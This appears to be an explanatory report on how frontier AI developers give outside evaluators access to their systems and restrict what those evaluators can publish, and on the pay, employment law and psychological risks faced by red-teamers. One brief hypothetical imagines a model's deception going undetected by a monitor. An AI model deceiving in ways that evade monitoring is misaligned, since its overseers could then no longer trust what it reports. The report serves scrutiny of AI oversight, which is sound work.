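METR's agreement with Anthropic is the broadest. METR's team has company hardware, a place in the office and access to internal tools. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

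Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose its examiner and negotiated the examiner's terms, which a bank can't do.

Anthropic gives SecureBio less freedom to publish than it gives METR. SecureBio needs approval to publish its current review, although it did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. An evaluator that hopes for better terms may find it harder to publish a severe report.

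OpenAI's agreement with METR is more tentative than the others. According to Mowshowitz, the company said that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and has reached only a preliminary agreement on the second, a test of its monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first would be narrower than METR had proposed. In its proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure, including the training code and OpenAI's simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

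### Redactions, interviews and disputes

A redaction right lets a developer have information removed from a report before publication, and it can be narrow or broad. Anthropic can redact only categories that the parties agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Readers would then know that the parties disagree but could not judge who was right.

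OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove any confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, Apollo might conclude that a monitor misses an important kind of deception, and OpenAI might redact the test results because they reveal how the monitor works. The public would learn the conclusion and that evidence for it exists, but would have to trust Apollo about the strength of that evidence, so the arrangement depends heavily on the evaluator's reputation.

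The rules for Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees are stricter still. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

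Attestation serves a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company should have a chance to correct errors before they appear in a report. But it also gives OpenAI control over testimony about its own conduct. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that colleagues routinely ignored a warning from the monitoring system. If nobody kept a record, Apollo could not verify this independently, and OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

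Transluce faces a different restriction. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish findings only about released models. That is a significant gap in an assessment of internal evaluations, because outsiders may know least about internal-only models. Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the people who oversee the company, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

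The same committee has a role in disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or approach the committee directly if that is not enough. Transluce calls the committee an independent oversight body, but it belongs to the foundation's board and is not an outside arbitrator.

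OpenAI makes the final decision on access. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and plans to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause, since a long list of refusals would look bad, but only if people read the list and care about it.

### AEF-1 and the right to describe the conditions

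Evaluators have tried to set their own common conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The standard covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR (2025), whose staff contributed to it. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

In that pilot, the facts relevant to independence include that there was no fee, that OpenAI paid the computing costs and that it had the power to approve staff. To judge access, readers would want to know which models and documents Transluce saw and which requests OpenAI declined. To judge transparency, they would need to know about the redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models. If every evaluator recorded such facts in the same form, readers could compare an assessment at OpenAI with one at Anthropic without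 reconstructing the terms from press releases.

An evaluator can follow a reporting standard only if its contract allows it to. The confidentiality clause that OpenAI published in 2025 makes the agreement's terms secret, so a tester would need permission to describe them. The embedded agreements restrict disclosure less. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential to the pilot. METR and Transluce also plan to describe the limits on their work.

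Disclosing the conditions of an evaluation doesn't improve them. An assessment is still limited even if the report accurately states that the evaluator had six weeks, could not interview the relevant engineers and had to leave out its most important result. A standard that evaluators write for themselves binds a developer only if the developer agrees to it in the contract.

Evaluators have asked for more than disclosure. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo warned in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Influence may be the hardest of these to guarantee in a contract. A developer can promise to read a report and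 reply by a certain date, but few would promise to stop a training run because an outsider recommended it.

### Did OpenAI provide employee-like access?

Critics immediately said that OpenAI's November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees help outsiders "find your blind spots".

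If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a concern in confidence would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo. Apollo may also miss reassuring information, such as an engineer's casual explanation of why an alarming result is a harmless error.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. His dismissal may give him a grievance against OpenAI, but he also has relevant experience as the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

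Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. According to OpenAI's statement in ITPro, this access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

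OpenAI also has a reasonable case for protecting trade secrets. Evaluators work for several developers, and even an honest researcher can't forget a useful training method when moving from one to another. Publication is riskier, because competitors can copy methods from a report and attackers can learn how safeguards work. Workplace messages are especially hard to share safely, because one channel may mix safety discussions with customer information and legal advice. If a company had to show everything to every assessor, it might admit fewer of them.

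Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for OpenAI to withhold a model's architecture or redact a training method. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, since the assessors have already accepted confidentiality duties and OpenAI can remove secrets from the report before publication. A company might want to prevent an untrained employee from revealing too much, but it could list forbidden subjects and still let the evaluator choose whom to interview.

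Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI with similar secrets, agreed to less restrictive terms with METR. METR has general access with listed exceptions, while OpenAI's assessors have access to listed materials for agreed purposes. METR's position is closer to an ordinary employee's, since colleagues usually share information unless there is a reason not to. By that measure, the published terms of OpenAI's agreements do not provide employee-like access. Transluce likewise describes its access during its own pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's.

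It is less certain whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise. The company called these agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The parties have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which no one forced on OpenAI. But he notes that the company presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the U.S. government, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

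How OpenAI and Anthropic compare also depends on the evaluator. OpenAI lets Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions, subject to redactions, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish at all. Anthropic has given employee-like access to one organisation so far, and METR has not yet published the report that would show how the access worked in practice.

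## How are individual red-teamers engaged and paid, and are they employees in law?

METR and Apollo Research could bargain with developers over their terms, but most individual red-teamers can't. They accept a standard agreement from the developer or from a company that supplies workers to it, which usually describes them as independent contractors. A court or labour agency may still decide that the company should have treated some of them as employees.

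### What individuals agree to

OpenAI published its terms for individual experts when it opened its Red Teaming Network to applicants in 2023. Members work under a non-disclosure agreement, and their projects may stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI pays members only for time spent on projects, so a member it never invites to one earns nothing. It chooses whom to invite to each project and told applicants not to expect to test every new model. A member might work as little as five hours in a year. Members may publish their own research and take other work, although OpenAI prefers people without conflicts of interest.

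These terms suit a professor with a salary better than someone who relies on testing for income. Scale AI engages contractors through a platform called Outlier, and its competitor Surge AI through DataAnnotation. Mercor recruits generalists and highly qualified professionals for AI companies. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former Outlier contractors complained of pay cuts, less work, and long unpaid onboarding sessions before new projects. Five people are too few to show how common these problems are.

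Contracts also determine who owns the work. Under U.S. copyright law, an employer owns what an employee writes as part of the job, while a contractor generally keeps the copyright until she signs it away, so companies ask contractors to assign their rights. Copyright covers the wording of a red-teamer's prompts but not the method of attack, so confidentiality clauses matter more to someone who wants to reuse a technique for another client.

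Under section 3351.5 of California's Labor Code, a person who creates a commissioned work is an employee for workers' compensation if a written contract declares it a "work made for hire", even if she is a contractor for every other purpose. A company can avoid this by having her assign the copyright instead, which transfers the same rights but can leave her without workers' compensation coverage.

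Platform agreements commonly require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and bar them from joining together in a class action. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that employers can enforce such bars even against employees. A worker who is owed a few hundred dollars has to bring her own case, which few lawyers would take.

California's Private Attorneys General Act also allows an employee to sue for penalties on the state's behalf. In *Adolph v. Uber* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a worker who must arbitrate her own claim can still seek penalties in court for violations against her colleagues. She must first establish that she is an employee.

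### Pay, and the hours that go unpaid

Pay rates vary widely, even within one company. Business Insider reported that Mercor offered some contractors $16 an hour for a project, although some had earned as much as $60 an hour on other Mercor projects. One worker described a project that Mercor closed and replaced with a similar one paying $10 less per hour. A contractor said workers had wanted to boycott the new rate but couldn't afford to lose the guaranteed income.

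Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claimed that its average rate was $95 an hour, against about $30 at Scale and Surge. His figure could be accurate even if many people earn $16. If a third of Mercor's paid hours were at $16, the rest would need to average about $134, which is plausible for doctors or lawyers. A generalist can therefore infer very little from the average about what she will earn. These figures also cover many kinds of data work, so they don't measure red-teamers' pay.

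The advertised rate also leaves out unpaid time. Suppose a platform advertises $30 an hour, and a worker completes a five-hour unpaid assessment followed by 20 hours of paid red-teaming. She earns $600 for 25 hours, or $24 an hour before tax. A shorter project lowers her effective rate further. If it closes after five paid hours, she earns $150 for ten hours, or $15 an hour.

Taxes widen the gap between a contractor's pay and an employee's. A self-employed worker in the United States pays both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. On $600 of income with no expenses, she owes about $85, compared with about $46 for an employee. She can deduct half of the $85 from her taxable income.

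Whether the platform owes her anything for the assessment depends on her employment status. California's minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90 an hour, and in *Armenta v. Osmose* (2005) a California appeals court held that employers must pay the minimum for each hour worked and can't use higher pay for some hours to cover unpaid ones. If the five hours counted as an employee's work, she could claim at least $84.50. Federal courts generally average pay over the workweek, so if she did everything in one week, her $24 average would exceed the federal minimum of $7.25.

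The platform could argue that a red-teamer wasn't yet working for it when she took the assessment. In *Johnson v. WinCo Foods* (2022), a federal appeals court applying California law held that applicants weren't employees when they took a drug test, so the company didn't have to pay them for the time. A court might treat a short skills test before the first assignment the same way. Unpaid onboarding for a second or third project is harder to defend, because the worker has already joined the platform and the training serves a particular client.

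Mercor's hourly rate of $16 was below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50. A genuine contractor in California can lawfully accept such a rate, but a misclassified employee could claim the missing 50 cents for every hour.

### The dismissals at Scale AI

Scale AI engaged workers for its Red Team, which tests AI models for potential risks, through staffing agencies such as HireArt, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Your assignment is terminated’*. Months after Meta bought nearly half of the company, Scale cut a dozen of the team's contractors, who learned by email that their assignments were ending.

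Scale had already cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Some of its largest clients compete with Meta, and Business Insider reported that OpenAI and Google paused work with Scale after Meta's investment. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different reason, telling Fortune (2025) that the company had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Under either explanation, a red-teamer could do good work and still lose the job because a client left.

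An agency worker's "assignment" is a placement with a client. When the placement ends, she may stay with the agency, but she earns nothing until it finds her another. Her eligibility for unemployment benefit in the meantime depends on whether she is the agency's employee.

Employee status wouldn't necessarily have saved these jobs, because most private employers in the United States can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. Employee status matters more for what workers can claim afterwards, including, in some cases, protection for having reported a danger.

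### California's ABC test

To defeat California's presumption of employment, the hirer must prove all three conditions in section 2775 of the Labor Code:

- **A:** The worker is free from the hirer's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- **C:** The worker regularly does this kind of work in a trade, occupation or business of her own, set up independently of the hirer.

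A platform red-teamer has a strong case for being an employee. Suppose she logs in when she likes and can decline any task, but the platform gives her detailed instructions, times her work and removes people whose review scores fall. Condition A could then go either way. The platform will struggle to prove condition B, because it sells model testing to developers and she does the testing. Condition C also favours her unless she runs her own red-teaming business, with clients or at least serious efforts to find them. Accounts on three platforms would show that she is free to work elsewhere, but they don't amount to a business. The platform has to prove every condition, so she would be an employee even if it failed only on B.

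Her claim would be less certain against the developer, which builds and sells models and could argue that adversarial testing is a separate service. In *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), which brought the test into California wage law, the state's Supreme Court explained that a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop works outside the shop's usual business, while a cake decorator who regularly works on a bakery's cakes is part of the bakery's. A developer that red-teams every major model before release looks more like the bakery, but the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

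A virologist who takes a two-day job directly with a developer chooses her own scenarios and method, so the developer can probably prove part A of the ABC test, that she is free from its control. Part B requires her work to fall outside the developer's usual business. The developer would argue that it makes software and needed a biologist's opinion, while she could answer that biological risk assessment is now a routine part of releasing a frontier model.

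Condition C may depend on what she does for the rest of the year. If she has an established consulting practice, the developer has a good argument that she meets it. If she is a university employee who has never consulted before, her expertise alone doesn't give her an independent business, so the test could make even an eminent professor an employee for two days.

Section 2782 of the Labor Code contains an exception for "data aggregators" that could change the answer for both women. It covers organisations that gather feedback on products, services or ideas from people willing to provide it. The worker must control the content of her feedback, exercise independent judgment, earn at least the equivalent of the minimum wage, and be able to refuse requests without penalty. If an arrangement meets these conditions, the older control test from *Borello* replaces the ABC test.

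A virologist's opinion on a model fits that description fairly well. A platform worker's attacks fit less well, especially if the platform chooses the type of attack or penalises refusals. It is also debatable whether someone who deliberately breaks a product is giving "feedback" on it. A platform that relies on the exception would have to count unpaid hours carefully, because low hourly earnings could disqualify it from the exception and bring back the ABC test.

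### The federal test and the rule of November 2026

The Labor Department's new rule on economic dependence is the latest of several reversals. The Department adopted a similar rule in 2021 and replaced it in 2024 with a test that weighed six factors without ranking them. In May 2025 it stopped applying the 2024 rule in its own enforcement, according to National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule*.

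The 2026 rule has two core factors, control and the chance of profit or loss. It also lists skill, the permanence of the relationship, and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production. If both core factors indicate the same status, they will very probably decide the case. The Department distinguishes integration from importance, so a test can be essential to a model's release and still be separate from its production.

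| Factor | Platform red-teamer | Virologist on a two-day job |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the work | Contractor, if she can refuse tasks freely and work for competitors | Contractor |
| Profit or loss | Employee, if she can earn more only by working longer or faster | Uncertain: she may negotiate her fee, but has little to gain or lose afterwards |
| Skill | Employee, if the platform supplies the training she needs | Contractor |
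| Permanence | Contractor for sporadic work; employee for continuous work | Contractor |
| Integrated unit of production | Probably employee, against a platform that sells the tests | Probably contractor, if she delivers a separate opinion |

The virologist is probably a contractor under this test. The platform worker's case is close because the two core factors can conflict. The Department rejected a proposal to let control alone decide such cases, so an investigator would have to compare the strength of the evidence on each core factor and then consider the remaining factors.

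Small changes to a platform's app could affect whether its workers count as employees. Seyfarth Shaw's *DOL Finalizes Independent Contractor Regulation Under The FLSA, FMLA, And MSPA* (2026) explains that withholding material information from workers, like penalizing them for refusing work, may point towards employee status. A platform that hides how disturbing a red-teaming task is until the worker accepts it would therefore be taking a legal risk. The Department of Labor also gives supervision by software the same weight as a manager's if the software does a job that a human manager used to do, such as checking each step of the work.

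The new rule reduces the risk that looking after contractors will turn them into employees, which companies sometimes worry about. Accepted health and safety standards don't ordinarily count as control, even when the law doesn't require them, and benefits are irrelevant to classification. So under the federal test, a platform could pay for counselling or limit daily exposure to violent material without making its red-teamers employees. Very detailed instructions about how, when or where to work could still count as control, even if the platform calls them safety measures.

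The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) says the rule follows federal appeals court decisions and will give workers and businesses greater clarity. When the Department proposed the rule in February 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Labor proposes new rule* called it a weaker standard that would make misclassification easier. Both could be right, since a clear rule can still leave more workers outside wage law. For a red-teamer in California, the ABC test still matters more.

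### The EU's presumption of employment

Under the EU Platform Work Directive, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, the law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work. The platform must then prove otherwise, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). In California, the presumption applies without the worker first having to show such facts. In the EU, national law, collective agreements and the case law of the Court of Justice determine which facts indicate direction and control.

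The directive covers much more than food delivery. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) gives translation as one example, and online red-teaming can also qualify if a platform organises the work and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The directive applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so an American company can't avoid it by contracting with a tester in Milan from abroad. A developer that directly hires one virologist for two days, without a platform or automated management, would normally fall outside it.

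Most governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for national laws. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as compliant. *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (Europinione, 2026), citing an analysis by a digital platform observatory, reports that Lithuania had joined them by the deadline. The analysis didn't include Malta and Cyprus among the four, although both already had laws that give platform workers employee status.

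A red-teamer in one of the other countries can't simply rely on the directive against a private platform. EU directives bind governments, and a court generally needs a national law to apply in a dispute between private parties. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and some countries' ordinary employment tests may already favour her. The European Commission can take governments that miss the directive's deadline to court, where they risk fines. Human Rights Watch suggests some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

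For a contract that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date, so a claim for earlier pay has to use the older rules.

The directive's presumption applies between the platform and the worker. A separate duty of equal treatment protects people who work through an intermediary, and governments can choose how to enforce it, for example by making the companies jointly liable. Poland's draft law would extend the presumption to intermediaries, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). That could help a red-teamer contracted to a staffing company that supplies a platform.

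Platforms must also explain their automated management to workers and give them human review of significant decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* describes. The directive prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A platform could offer a distressed red-teamer a counsellor, but it would breach the directive if it used software to infer her distress from her typing.

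The United Kingdom has no equivalent presumption, but it recognises a status called "worker", between employee and independent contractor. Workers get the minimum wage and paid holiday but not all of an employee's rights. In *Uber v. Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers had this status, partly because Uber set their fares and used ratings to control them. A red-teamer whose platform fixes her pay and removes her for low scores could make a similar argument.

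### Lawsuits against data-work companies

Several workers have asked California courts to apply these rules to data work. In December 2024 Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid its contractors. Amber Rogowicz, another former Scale worker, brought a similar case in January 2025, alleging that she was paid less than the minimum wage. Scale disputed the claims. A third suit, filed the same month, concerned psychological injury.

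The U.S. Department of Labor had also been investigating whether Scale complied with federal wage law. It dropped the investigation in May 2025, TechCrunch reported. That decision wasn't a ruling that Scale had classified its workers correctly under federal law or California's stricter test, and it doesn't prevent workers from suing.

Surge AI faced a proposed class action in California in May 2025. The plaintiff, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier, alleged that the company misclassified the people who work on its platforms and didn't pay them for training. Surge said the suit had no merit. The training claim resembles the complaints about Outlier's onboarding, and the amount at stake would grow with every project that requires a new training course.

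These are allegations, and a worker who proves that a task was tedious or badly paid still has to prove that the company owed her an employee's wages. Settlements and individual arbitration can end such cases before a judge rules on whether the workers were employees. A settlement is weak evidence that the company broke the law, since defending a class action can cost more than settling it.

Losing a misclassification case could be expensive for a platform. Besides back pay, California allows penalties of $5,000 to $25,000 per violation for wilful misclassification. Five unpaid hours per worker at the state's 2026 minimum wage would come to $845,000 for 10,000 workers, before any penalties. Each worker would be owed only $84.50, which a red-teamer might reasonably ignore, so the bar on class actions is very valuable to a platform.

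### Google, GlobalLogic and joint employment

Some testers can easily prove that they are employees but dispute who employs them. Under the doctrine of joint employment, two companies can be responsible for the same worker if both have enough control over the job.

Google hired GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi, to provide raters, who judge and correct the answers of AI products. This work is closer to evaluation than to red-teaming. GlobalLogic engaged some of the raters through other staffing companies. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 raters had lost their jobs the previous month during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some said that GlobalLogic had punished them for organising, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise.

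Google responded that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their employment and working conditions. If so, a union of raters would negotiate with GlobalLogic, which can't spend more than its contract with Google allows. If Google is a joint employer, it would have to bargain too, and it could be liable for unlawful retaliation it took part in.

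The law has since become more favourable to companies in Google's position. In 2026 the NLRB withdrew a broader rule from 2023 and restored its 2020 standard, according to Duane Morris. Under that standard, a company is a joint employer only if it exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over essential terms of employment, such as pay, hours, hiring, dismissal or supervision. It isn't enough that Google could have demanded such control in its contract.

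Detailed rating guidelines are hard to classify under the 2020 standard. Routine instructions about what work to do, or where and when to do it, don't amount to direct supervision, but instructions about how to do it may. Google could argue that its guidelines merely define an acceptable result, as a customer would, while raters could argue that guidelines which determine every judgment also determine how they work. Evidence that Google corrected individual raters or chose whom to dismiss would support the raters' case much more strongly than the guidelines do.

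Joint employment under labour law doesn't automatically make a company liable for wages. Under a separate California rule, Labor Code section 2810.3, a business that uses a labour contractor's workers for its regular work shares liability for their wages and workers' compensation cover, even if it doesn't control their daily tasks. The rule exempts businesses that have fewer than 25 workers or use no more than five workers from such contractors at a time.

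A dozen agency red-teamers would exceed the limit of five. But the statute defines regular work as work on the client's premises or worksite, and many red-teamers work from home. If a home office doesn't count as the client's worksite, a company could avoid its share of the liability by letting people work remotely. An unpaid agency worker should therefore claim against the agency first and treat the client's liability as a fallback.

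### The case for flexible work

Companies have good reasons not to employ every tester, since the skills they need change from one release to the next. OpenAI wants new perspectives in each red-teaming campaign, which a fixed staff would struggle to provide. Contracting also suits experts with full-time jobs, who may be happy to help for five hours a year, but not if they have to join another employer's payroll and follow its rules.

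For some people, platform work pays better than the alternatives and fits around study or childcare. If platforms had to employ everyone, they might hire fewer people and expect regular hours. People who want occasional work could then lose it, while those who depend on the platform for a living would gain wages and insurance. Mercor's contractors who couldn't afford to boycott a $16 rate probably depended on it for a living, even if they could choose their own hours.

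Employment can also be flexible. Neither federal nor California law requires fixed weekly hours, and an employer can let employees choose their shifts. Contractor status mainly saves a company the cost of minimum pay, overtime, insurance and administration. Administration is a serious objection to employing a virologist for two days, but a weak one when a platform manages thousands of people through software that already records their hours.

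In 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, which lets companies treat app-based drivers as contractors in return for guaranteed earnings, accident insurance and, for those who drive enough, money towards health cover. The earnings guarantee covers time spent on trips but not time spent waiting for them. The law doesn't apply to red-teamers. A similar law for data work would need to cover time spent on assessments and onboarding, because workers complain about those hours most.

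Platforms could fix that problem without waiting for legislation. In the example of the $30-an-hour job, paying the full rate for the assessment would cost $150 and raise the worker's pay from $24 to $30 per hour worked.

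## Who answers for psychological harm to red-teamers?

Employment status also affects what a red-teamer can claim if the work makes her ill. An employee can usually get treatment and part of her lost wages without proving anyone was at fault. A contractor generally has to sue and prove that the company was careless.

### What the work exposes people to

A red-teamer who tests whether a model will produce abusive content has to ask for it. She might study how members of a hate group talk, write to the model as one of them, read the reply, and rephrase her request until the model complies. She may also play a vulnerable user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a red team succeeds by finding increasingly harmful material, so red-teamers who do their job well read worse material. Microsoft's red team acknowledges in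 *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that its members may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing output. Other red-teamers, such as those who try to make a coding agent leak a password, may see nothing upsetting.

Content moderators, who check social media posts for rule violations, see similar material, but red-teamers also help create it. Gillespie and colleagues think this can cause moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's own moral code. They quote a red-teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A red-teamer who believes that may start to question her own character when she does well at the job.

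Moderators have the harder job in one respect, because they watch recordings of real violence while red-teamers usually read machine-written fiction. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, reply that people can find a simulation distressing even when they know it is one. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text. Most red-teaming of language models resembles the text version, and a brief rise in stress is much less serious than an illness.

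### Effects measured in red-teamers

Researchers have studied very few red-teamers directly. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people from regional South Korean universities, whose graduates face a common prejudice that they are inferior. In a single session of 120 to 150 minutes, each participant tried to make a language model express that prejudice. The researchers measured participants' mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the task, and interviewed them. The task had harmful psychological effects, including stress and negative thoughts about the participants' own group, but participants also felt empowered by protecting others from harmful AI.

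One session can't show what months of red-teaming would do. The researchers also excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, which was a sensible precaution but removed the people who might have reacted worst. But attacking one's own identity may be more painful than most red-teaming, so the study could overstate the usual effect as easily as understate it.

Interviews provide more worrying evidence. According to Pendse and colleagues, red-teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, and felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. Such interviews show that some red-teamers suffer, but not how many or whether they suffer more than people in other difficult jobs.

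Anthropic got a more positive result from the well-being questionnaires it gave to crowdworkers in its early red-teaming project, who said they felt good about their tasks. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it doesn't contradict the interviews, because spending an afternoon provoking a chatbot is a very different job from writing child-abuse scenarios every day.

### What researchers infer from other work

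Much of the case for protecting red-teamers rests on studies of content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. That pattern is consistent with the work causing harm, but a one-time survey can't rule out other explanations.

*I've Seen Enough* (2025) used a better design. It covered moderators working for contractors in several countries and moderators in the United States, and compared the American group with people who did technical support or data labelling. The researchers concluded that moderation may put some workers at higher risk, but did not claim that it causes mental illness, because they had not assessed anyone before the job began. They suggested that red-teamers could face a similar risk from repeated exposure, pressure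 and poor support, but did not measure that risk.

Pendse and colleagues also compare red-teamers with actors, therapists and war photographers. These comparisons are useful for designing safeguards but are poor evidence of how often red-teamers fall ill. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both this essay and the one by Gillespie and colleagues, so the agreement between the two essays is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

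The reliance on moderators could matter in court. Gillespie and colleagues note that the standard American diagnostic manual recognises repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and that moderators have used this in lawsuits. If a red-teamer did the same, the defendant could reply that a murder invented by a model is not a traumatic event as the manual defines it. The red-teamer might do better to rely on a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, which doesn't require such an event.

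### Workers' compensation or a negligence suit

Most U.S. states require employers to buy workers' compensation insurance. It pays for an injured employee's treatment and part of their lost wages, regardless of who was at fault, but pays nothing for pain and suffering. In exchange, the employee usually loses the right to sue the employer for negligence. California sets out this arrangement in sections 3600 and 3602 of its Labor Code.

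Psychological claims are harder to win than claims for physical injuries. Under section 3208.3, a California employee needs a diagnosed disorder and must prove that events at work account for more than half of its cause. She must also have worked for that employer for a total of at least six months, unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused the injury. A red-teamer who becomes ill in the third month of a contract may lose for that reason alone, and the employer could still argue that she can't sue. Florida is stricter, since its workers' compensation law doesn't cover a mental injury caused by stress alone.

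A genuine contractor who sues for negligence must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her illness. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress. She must therefore show a more specific duty, such as one the company took on by promising her a therapist.

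The company may also argue that she was responsible for her own safety. In *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (2021), a self-employed window washer fell from a roof, and the same court held that a person who hires a contractor generally delegates to the contractor responsibility for known hazards at the workplace. A red-teamer can reasonably reply that a window washer can inspect the roof and choose his equipment, while a platform may choose her topics and set her quota. The rule also has exceptions for hirers who conceal a hazard or whose own control over the work contributes to the injury. Most of these cases concern buildings and machinery, so it is uncertain how they apply to disturbing text.

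A misclassified red-teamer may be in the strongest position. If she is legally an employee and the company bought no workers' compensation cover for her, section 3706 of the Labor Code lets her sue for full damages. Section 3708 then presumes that the employer's negligence caused the injury, and the company has to prove otherwise. By treating her as a contractor, the company could therefore lose its main protection against her lawsuit.

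Employees in the United Kingdom don't have to give up negligence claims in exchange for insurance. But in *Hatton v. Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that an employee with a stress-related illness must show that her employer could reasonably have foreseen it. The court added that an employer who offers confidential counselling is unlikely to be in breach of duty, which gives British companies a legal reason to provide it.

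### When an agency stands in between

A red-teamer employed by a staffing agency can claim workers' compensation through the agency. She may still want to sue the client, because the client chose the disturbing topics and probably has more money.

In California, a client that directs the daily work of an agency's red-teamer as an employer would may count as her second employer, known as a special employer. Workers' compensation then generally blocks her from suing the client as well as the agency. If the client leaves the work to the agency, *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993) generally prevents a contractor's employee from suing the contractor's client. She has the best chance of suing successfully when the client kept control over a dangerous part of the job without becoming her employer. This might apply to a client that sets the number of violent prompts per shift but leaves supervision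 to the agency.

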